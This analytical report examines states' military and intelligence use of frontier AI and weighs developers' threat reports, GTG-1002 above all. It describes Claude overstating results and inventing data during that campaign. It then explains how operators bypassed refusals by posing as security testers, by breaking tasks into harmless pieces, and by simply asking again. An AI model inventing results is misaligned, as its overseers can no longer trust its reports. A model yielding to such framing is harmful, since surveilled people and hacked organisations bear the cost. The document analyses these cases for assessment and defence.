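# Strategic and military use of frontier AI by states: evidence and assessment

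## What counts as state use of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Governments use these models for espionage, surveillance, propaganda, weapons engineering and military planning. The work often consists of ordinary tasks such as writing software, translating, sifting large bodies of text and drafting documents. Some of this use is under contract with the company that built the model, some breaks that company's rules, and some runs on private machines where the company cannot see it. Most of what the public knows about the rule-breaking comes from two American developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models).

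### Models, hosts and agents

In practice, "frontier AI" in this field means the products of the leading developers, including some that are no longer the most capable. A leading model one year may be a cheap option the next, and state users do not always have the newest one. Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report, in which a developer describes misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. The people in those cases used the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which have tighter safeguards, appeared in a single case of distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with models from Anthropic's weakest class.

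A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, for example, it goes to machines that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns in the traffic and close the user's account.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023. A ministry that runs a copy on its own computers sends no data to the developer, and the developer cannot end the ministry's access by closing an account.

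An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who scheduled thirteen agents to visit US military and government websites and download contract postings and other public material. The agents kept collecting while the operators were away. An accompanying program summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report.

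### Three kinds of use

Authorised military use is use by armed forces or intelligence services under an agreement with the developer or a supplier. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes a borderline case in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, was evaluating Claude's knowledge of nuclear and radiological dangers in a classified environment. The agency is civilian and the purpose was testing, but the arrangement was otherwise typical of authorised military use: it had a negotiated agreement, a closed setting and government staff doing work too sensitive for the company to do alone.

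State misuse is use by or for a state that breaks the developer's terms, whether or not the use is illegal or immoral. Use can break the terms because of the task or the user's location. Anthropic, for example, prohibits weapons design and non-consensual surveillance, and it refuses service to certain regions whatever the task. It banned one China-based user, who was drafting papers for a naval weapon, on both grounds. Harmless use can also count as misuse, as it would if a civil servant in an excluded country evaded the regional block to have Claude polish a speech. A bombing plan drawn up under a contract that allows such work would not count, even if the bombing were illegal or immoral.

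Private use of open-weight models is the hardest kind to document. A licence may forbid military applications, but the developer cannot see how a model is used once it has been downloaded. Evidence has to come from other sources, much as governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have long used recovered hardware and public information to learn about weapons programmes.

A single project can involve more than one of these. One researcher in China used Claude to build military software and connected it to a separate model that the researcher hosted on an internal network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model, and similarly notes that people choose different models for different stages of the work. Even a developer that monitors its own service closely may therefore see only one stage.

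### The same file under three sets of terms

An operation in China used Claude to translate, summarise and draft files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders and Tibetan Buddhists. These were files of the kind that cover a person's birth date, travel, associates, past scandals and anything else that might serve as leverage. The operation's templates included a heading for exploitable weak points. Anthropic judged the operation to be aligned with the Chinese government and banned the accounts, so it counts as state misuse.

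Now suppose that an intelligence service holds an agreement with Anthropic that permits the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its analyst could ask the same model for much the same file, and that would be authorised use. (The example is hypothetical. What real agreements permit varies.)

In Mali, a consultant whom Anthropic believes to be working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a language model installed on the premises to write a dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. Anthropic does not name that model, but it is probably an open-weight one. The consultant's use of Claude was state misuse, and Anthropic ended it with a ban, but the ban did not affect the installed platform.

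The three cases may be indistinguishable to the person in the file, but they differ in who can find out and who can stop it. Legality is a separate matter. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records may be disclosed, and the consultant removed that check from the component that writes the dossiers.

### How close the user stands to the state

A state-linked actor is a person or group that a government employs, contracts or tasks. Reports use looser terms, such as "aligned" or "nexus", which can cover anyone from a police officer to a volunteer who has never met a government official.

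Use of a model is most closely tied to a state when a state agency is itself the user. Anthropic believes that a municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and that a local state security bureau wrote its own manual on prompting the model. It attributes with high confidence other surveillance work to two units of Iran's paramilitary and domestic security apparatus, partly because it found the users responding to tasks from senior officials.

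Work by contractors is harder to classify. One operation in China produced daily government briefings on dissidents, some recommending measures that only a state could take. Anthropic attributes it, with medium confidence, to a contractor. In another operation, someone tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria, and Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than an officer. In both cases, there is more doubt about who employed the operator than about whom the work served.

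A state-funded researcher is less closely tied to the state, since a government can fund a laboratory without directing each experiment. One state-supported scientist used Claude to build an atlas of venom compounds and software for designing molecules with paralysing or painkilling effects. Anthropic withholds the country's name and does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm. Counting this as state use is defensible, but the funding alone does not establish that any official asked for a weapon.

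A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and sorted the training images into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems classed as friendly. The team used eight of its nine accounts for ordinary freelance jobs. Its members claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other Russian bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was probably not a state entity. If the claim were true, the team would look much more like state contractors.

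Sometimes a group's tie to a state is inferred from geography. Anthropic located a missile-engineering group in northern Yemen but named no organisation. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) identified the territory as controlled by the Iran-backed Houthi rebels, and JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* inferred from the stated missile range that the group was probably Houthi. That is plausible but still an inference, and the Houthis govern territory without being a generally recognised state.

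The attributions in these examples are Anthropic's own. Outside sources have confirmed a few others. For example, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people in it.

### How capable the models are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. Its "50% time horizon", proposed by Kwa, West and colleagues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays press coverage of the chart's update of 20 November 2026. OpenAI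 estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents working alone inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Models are weaker at judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that models fail at real work on much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. This evidence suggests that a government office could give an agent an afternoon of technical work with roughly even odds of success, but would still want people to decide what was worth doing. The operators in Anthropic's hacking cases worked this way, delegating much of the labour but choosing the targets themselves.

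### What became public, and when

Public knowledge of state use of frontier AI begins on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI each published an account of state-backed hackers using OpenAI's models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). Both companies named the same five groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) ties two of them to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models to translate technical papers, gather information on organisations, fix code and draft phishing material. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave hackers little beyond what existing tools offered. Microsoft's account supports OpenAI's but is not fully independent, because Microsoft worked with OpenAI on the investigation and is a major investor in it.

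A year later the assessment had changed only somewhat. In March 2025 Anthropic saw early warning signs in its own tests, but wrote that its models did not pose substantially elevated risks to national security. The models could not yet break through a simulated network of about fifty machines without specialised tools. In November 2025 the company published the first report of a largely automated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group.

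Anthropic's 154-page report of 10 September 2026 covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It appears to be the first report by any developer on conventional weapons work, though Anthropic says only that the category is new since its own last report. Anthropic does say that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of biological misuse. By 12 September, Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) had summarised the cases for the news site Axios under the headings of war, spying and repression.

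These are publication dates, so they are a poor guide to when states began these uses. The test results suggest that better models partly explain the step from translation help in 2024 to automated intrusion in 2025. Developers may also have searched harder for misuse, and the dates alone cannot separate the two causes. Coverage is also uneven. Threat reports cover state misuse of hosted models, while authorised use becomes public through contracts and official statements. Private use of open-weight models may never become public, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

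Four questions follow. What do the documented cases establish about how states use these models, and how much the models add to what states could already do? How reliable are developers' accounts of misuse on their own services? Should governments treat frontier AI as a strategic technology (one whose control affects the balance of power between states) or as something that can be made into a weapon? Do claims of foreign use lead governments and companies to build faster, or with less care, than they otherwise would?

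## How developers' threat reports are made and what they can show

Developers write threat reports from their own records. Staff notice suspicious use of a model, work out who is behind it, close the accounts and later choose some of the cases for publication. State use can be missed at every step, so the published cases are much better evidence that it happens than of how often.

### From first suspicion to publication

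Many cases start with an automated flag from one of the developer's classifiers, which are programs that score exchanges for signs of prohibited use and can block them. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, along with every other exchange connected with the application. Staff investigated anyway because the supposedly civilian research was due to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

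Other cases start with a tip. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about operators who kept returning to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found a Kenyan political campaign using Claude.

Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same people. In two cases involving Chinese police and state security, for example, the users shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while a single account that Anthropic examined belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

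Some users make attribution easy by revealing who they work for. Staff at three Iranian propaganda bodies used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, then repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. Anthropic checked these statements against branded document footers and public sources. A disciplined intelligence officer would leave much less evidence of their affiliation.

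After that, Anthropic bans the accounts and adds what it has learned to its detection systems. It informs authorities, other companies or victims when it considers this appropriate. In its weapons cases, it says that disrupting an operation means banning every account it could link to the actor, and that this shut down the whole operation. The second claim is too strong, because a group of rocket engineers in Yemen had already built simulation software that ran without Claude. Bans can also be short-lived. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days.

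Developers publish only some cases. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

### What the developer can see

A developer can usually read a user's prompts, the model's answers and any files the user uploads. If the model is working as an agent, the developer can also read the commands it issues. With this access, a developer may see people planning an influence operation, while outside researchers tend to discover one when its posts are already circulating.

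Once the material leaves the service, the developer knows little more than anyone else. Anthropic uses public sources, data from other companies and press reports to find out what happened next. It inferred that the Yemeni group's rocket test had failed, because the engineers came back within hours to ask Claude why. A Turkish company's election platform in Malaysia recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but the figures came from the operator's own dashboard and Anthropic could not verify them.

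An AI developer also cannot see work done on other models. It cannot see some of the work done on its own models either, because certain customers use services with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. The chikungunya platform used one of these services to hide content from Anthropic. The people who built the platform were exposed partly because they used ordinary accounts for their own programming.

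What the developer sees may be untrue, because users lie about their jobs to get past safeguards and some exaggerate their own importance. Even a full record of what someone typed therefore leaves out some of what that person did, and sometimes misrepresents it.

### GTG-1002: the campaign

The automated espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 is the best test of how much outsiders can check in a developer's threat report. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the full account. The company detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. It labelled the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's numbering system) and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

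The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to standard open-source hacking tools. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Claude reported its findings and waited for the operator's approval before breaking in. It then collected passwords and keys, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operator approved what to take. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work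 for legitimate security firms testing defences. Each task also looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic's headline figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it is not clear what this is a percentage of. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, while Anthropic's web summary applies it to the whole campaign. The company based the figure on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, and published no calculation.

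The full report gives two example timelines. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic assigns to people. Anthropic's figure is probably an informed estimate of something other than time.

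It also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions during the attacks in each campaign.

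Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company first wrote in its web summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, so software was clearly driving the model, but the rate is weak evidence of how much judgement the model exercised.

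### GTG-1002: the dispute

The sharpest complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as server addresses and file signatures, that defenders can search for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, raised this objection and added that the techniques in the report were off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

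Klein replied, through CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. This reasonably answers the charge that the company had left defenders with nothing, but it does not help anyone outside those agreements check whether the account is accurate.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was. These are better questions than whether there were indicators, because an indicator such as a server address can confirm a break-in but cannot show whether Claude or a person chose the next step.

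Others doubted that the attack was possible as described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get models to comply when everyone else met refusals, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate*. An Iranian malware case that Anthropic reported later offers an explanation. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the job into smaller pieces. Outside research also supports the general method. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework in 2025 and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

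The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited similarities in infrastructure and behaviour to earlier Chinese state operations, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. That is possible, but convenience and the quality of the model would also explain the choice. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied involvement, which one would expect whether or not the claim was true.

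Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, supplied some of the missing detail. It described an attack in which the AI exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. The AI took keys and access tokens from those systems, used them to move further, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A human directed the final download. This partly answers Easterly's question about how the agents operated, but the study gives no error rate or count of interventions.

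The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic described it, because the company admitted failures that weakened its own story and the method is technically plausible. But the state attribution depends partly on evidence that the public cannot examine, and the 80 to 90% figure is weak evidence of what AI can do alone. Retellings have also exaggerated the results. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

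### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report discloses more. It names the attackers' malware in a Russian espionage operation, including the Windows programs PowerChrome and WUEngine and the Android program GiftDrop. It lists network addresses or Telegram identifiers for several criminal groups. It also lists fake news sites and social media accounts for the influence cases, and includes archived copies of published posts for a few of them.

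Beaumont's complaint therefore no longer applies to much of what Anthropic publishes. A security team can search its logs for the listed addresses, and a journalist can open a Sputnik Africa post that Anthropic matched word for word to Claude's output. Neither can see the conversations with Claude, so both still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude did.

The weapons and biology chapters contain no such lists. In the biology cases, Anthropic also withholds the countries, the institutions and specific details of the agents and techniques, partly because naming the scientists could expose them to harm. Anthropic has sound reasons for withholding this information, but the omissions mean that outsiders can check the least about the cases with the most serious potential consequences.

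### How attributions are worded

Anthropic does not attach probabilities to its confidence levels, and it often uses other phrases instead. The examples below show the range.

| Anthropic's wording | What the judgement is about | Grounds made public |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | A Chinese state-sponsored group ran GTG-1002 | Similarities to earlier operations, choice of targets, working hours; other evidence withheld |
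| High confidence | Officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A standing instruction file named senior officials as the intended recipients |
| Medium confidence | A contractor, rather than a Chinese state body, produced briefings on dissidents | Government formats, daily volume, proposals that only a state could carry out |
| Low confidence | A contractor, rather than a Chinese security officer, tried to recruit informants in Syria | Targets that matched state priorities; draft bids for government clients |
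| "Consistent with" public reporting | A Russian espionage operator belonged to the hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard | Language, methods and targets |
| "Likely" | A consultant in Bamako worked with Mali's intelligence service | The surveillance platform that the consultant built |
| "Cannot verify" | Russian state bodies funded a drone team | The team's own claims |
| "Cannot attribute" to a specific entity | An unnamed user in China worked on an anti-torpedo system | Documents written to win a defence manufacturer's approval |

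A confidence level applies only to a specific claim in a report. In the Syrian case, the low confidence concerns the person's employer, not the link to China. "Cannot attribute" is similarly narrow. Anthropic could not name the company or person behind the anti-torpedo work, but it still judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to supply the navy.

The two high-confidence judgements rest on different kinds of evidence. One draws on an instruction file that names its intended readers. This is direct evidence of whom the work was for, although a contractor could exaggerate its connections. The other draws on working hours and similarities to earlier operations, which are circumstantial. They can add up to a strong case, but an outsider cannot tell whether they do without seeing the withheld material.

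### Selection and the missing total

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their study is the closest thing to a statistical survey of such misuse on Claude, but the sample was not random because they chose accounts with enough recorded detail to classify the attackers' techniques. It excludes anyone Anthropic never detected, and probably also anyone banned after two suspicious prompts.

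There is also no published count of all state use, harmful or otherwise, to compare the cases with. Anthropic came closest when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. This finding usefully balances a report with many cases of weapons work and espionage, but the search covered only research connected with institutions that the company already regarded as adversarial. Without a similar search of institutions in friendly states, there is no way to tell whether the share of potentially harmful research is unusual.

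Anthropic's regional restrictions also distort the picture, because logging in from an excluded country is enough for a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two scientists for this reason. They were redesigning toxins and venom compounds, and the biological classifier had let most of their work through. The same research might never have led to a ban if they had worked in a country that Anthropic serves. An allied army that uses the model under contract does not appear in a misuse report, whatever it does with the results.

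The reports do not simply follow American foreign policy, however. Anthropic blamed officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, for a covert campaign that included ghost-written testimony for a United Nations body. It also exposed commercial operations that it traced to companies in France and Turkey. The bias comes more from where Anthropic sells and what it looks for than from a refusal to embarrass friendly governments.

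A simple count of published cases can mislead when a developer detects a larger share of one state's operations than another's. Suppose that State A and State B each carry out 100 prohibited operations on the same model in a year. The developer detects 20% of A's operations, perhaps because investigators know its habits well, and 5% of B's. If it publishes everything it finds, readers see 20 cases from A and 5 from B, even though both states carried out the same number.

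Readers know only the number of published cases, which is the number of operations multiplied by the share detected and by the share of those that the developer chooses to publish. If State B had carried out 200 operations, it would have 10 published cases, and State A would still look twice as active despite carrying out half as many operations. State C could do the same work 100 times under a contract that allows it and have no published cases.

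Trends can have the same problem. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for the model's ability to help, and up to 30 for actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second.

Better detection alone could produce this rise. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 serious and 1,000 minor offenders in each half of the year, and none of them change their behaviour. The developer catches 20% of the minor offenders in both halves, but the share of serious offenders it catches rises from 10% to 25%. Serious offenders then make up 100 of the 300 caught in the first half (33%) and 250 of the 450 caught in the second (56%).

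Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also point to growth in techniques used after attackers enter a network, but catching more serious attackers would also make those techniques appear more often in the data. Anthropic expanded its detection after GTG-1002, during the second half of the study. Still, detection would have had to improve a great deal to explain the whole change, so some real growth in serious use seems more likely than none.

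### Measuring uplift without a comparison

Anthropic defines uplift in its cyber cases as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than it would have caused without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. The definition is sensible, but applying it to GTG-1002 requires estimating how much harm the same people would have done to the same organisations without Claude. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten. He may well be right, but this is an expert's guess about labour, and we can't tell from it whether a state that can easily hire ten hackers would have stolen any less.

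The estimate of uplift in a bird flu case has the same weakness. Anthropic read the researcher's exchanges with two of its weaker models, considered what those models could do, and concluded that they had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and design. People who saw the full conversations made this judgement carefully, but they were assessing how much their own company's product had helped someone plan dangerous experiments.

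AI models also do part of the measuring. Claude grades users' technical sophistication for Guru and colleagues' risk scores, and Anthropic's investigators used it extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data. There may be no practical alternative with so much text, but this use of AI gives outsiders another reason to want access to a sample of the underlying records. Guru and colleagues tested one possible distortion by removing the sophistication grade, and the six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order.

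A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks, some with access to AI models and some without. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the full series, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent four people and five. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

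Anthropic's threat reports cover experienced state-linked users working on real projects, but they have no comparison group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had one, but it tested novices using models from mid-2025. For now, claims that a model saved a state team time on particular tasks are credible where the logs show it doing those tasks, but claims about how much more the state achieved by using it are much weaker.

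### Why developers publish

Developers benefit from publishing these reports, which can make a company look vigilant for catching spies and technically impressive for building a model that can do most of a spy's work. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the GTG-1002 report as "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer. In the same report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, and advised security teams to experiment with AI.

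Developers can also benefit politically from these reports. According to TechRadar, some researchers suspected that the report was meant to promote the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. The conflict of interest is clearest in the section on distillation, where Anthropic accuses named Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities. The accusations may be true, but Anthropic investigated and published them itself while also being the injured party.

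Disclosure also has drawbacks for developers. It reminds customers that staff may read their conversations, can teach attackers what gave them away, and exposes the developer's own failures. Anthropic admitted that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude had complied across many sessions without any intervention, and that in another a user had overcome a correct refusal by asking again. Anthropic would have left these failures out if it had wanted only good publicity.

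Readers can roughly weigh a developer's statement by whether it hurts or helps the developer. An admission that safeguards failed, or that the model invented its results, deserves more trust than a claim to have found the first case of its kind. Anthropic's remark that its safeguards forced the bird flu researcher onto weaker models has elements of both. It reports a real limit on what the researcher could get, but it also makes the company's newer products look good.

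Reports from several companies still give an incomplete picture. OpenAI, which had been publishing threat reports for two years by February 2026, also presents selected case studies rather than totals. It finds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, which limits how much of an operation any developer can see. Readers also cannot add the companies' cases together, because an operator banned by one developer may start using another's models, as the Kenyan tip suggests.

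Google's published tracker of attempts to distil models covers a narrower problem. Microsoft can contribute a different kind of evidence because its security staff study attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 they described the method behind a Russian hotel Wi-Fi campaign that Anthropic later reported from the attackers' side. Agreement between accounts from these two sides is much stronger evidence than two developers reaching similar conclusions from their own logs.

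Another organization can publish a developer's findings without independently checking them. The telecommunications company Verizon included some of Guru and colleagues' results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but the underlying observations were Anthropic's. A stronger check would let independent reviewers examine, under confidentiality, a random sample of banned accounts and some accounts that the developer had cleared. They could then estimate how often the developer wrongly accuses users and how often it misses real misuse.

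## How states obtain frontier models

Some governments buy access to frontier models under contract. Others use accounts that the developer's rules prohibit, or run open-weight models on their own machines. A developer can end a contract and make prohibited accounts harder to keep, but it can do almost nothing about a model that someone has already downloaded. Distillation adds to this problem because most of the companies that Anthropic accuses of using it to copy Claude also publish their own models' weights.

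### Contracts and special versions

Unlike an ordinary account, a contract lets government staff put classified material into the model, often on a network cut off from the public internet, and negotiate exceptions to the usual rules. Developers also build special versions for governments. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said they refused less often when working with classified material.

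Access by contract is in principle the easiest kind to cut off, since a company can decline to sign or renew. But a developer may be unable to read a customer's prompts on a classified network, so it has to trust the customer to keep to the terms. American developers are unlikely to sign such contracts with the Chinese, Russian or Iranian governments, so those governments' agencies have to get access in other ways.

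### Ordinary accounts

Anthropic does not offer service in China, Russia or Iran. People there who successfully disguise their location get the same model as any paying customer, with the same safeguards.

State hackers also use ordinary accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Google's Gemini models in late 2025 to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. One China-based group used Gemini several days a week. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it tied to these groups. It had not seen any of the groups gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

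A state that relies on a foreign company for its models is exposed to that company, so an intelligence service has good reason to keep its most sensitive work on its own machines.

### Resellers and stolen credentials

Resellers hold many accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. Some of their access comes from stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program call a model. State users of a reseller need no accounts of their own, and their activity appears under someone else's name.

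The clearest examples of stolen keys in Anthropic's September report come from people outside government. One hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, and a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks. A state service could do the same. Buying access carries a risk of fraud. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that connected to a different model, and also stole its customers' credentials.

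Some state users have reached Claude, an American model, without knowing it. Anthropic says that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented its answers as their own. One customer, probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. An IT operator handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry reached Claude through DeepSeek and exposed working credentials for a government database. Anthropic was able to see both users' files because their requests went to Claude.

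Developers can disrupt resellers but have not managed to shut them down. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Open-weight models and the lag

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can train it further on secret data and stop it from refusing certain requests. The ministry needs competent engineers to do this and has to accept a model somewhat less capable than the best.

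Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

METR's measure gives a rough idea of how much such a lag reduces the length of task a model can handle. If that length doubles every four months, a model four months behind the leader handles tasks about half as long, and one seven months behind handles tasks a bit under a third as long. This assumes that the lag is similar on METR's tasks, which neither estimate shows. Open-weight models may also do better on tests than in long, messy projects.

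Denying a state access to frontier models therefore delays it by months. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025. If the seven-month estimate applied then, open-weight models as good at cyber tasks as the one the attackers used would have been available by about April 2026. Such a delay can matter a great deal if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, but it matters much less for translating intercepted letters or writing files on dissidents, which year-old models already do well enough.

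### The distillation claims of September 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of prompting Claude more than 16 million times through about 24,000 false accounts. It argued that this undermined US export controls (Fortune, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba, whose laboratory makes the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

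Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then published a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that the copying had gone on since at least late 2024 and that its targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Two days later, Anthropic named seven China-based laboratories, each of which it identified with high confidence. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as three full months.

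| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
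| MiniMax | no total given | | |
| SenseTime | no total given | | |

The totals make a poor ranking because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, so programs were clearly sending the requests. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell in May or later, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day. The bans had not stopped the copying. Either it sped up after Anthropic had found it, or Anthropic became better at recognising it.

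According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect such conversations. Limits on a laboratory's own accounts would not prevent the purchase of transcripts.

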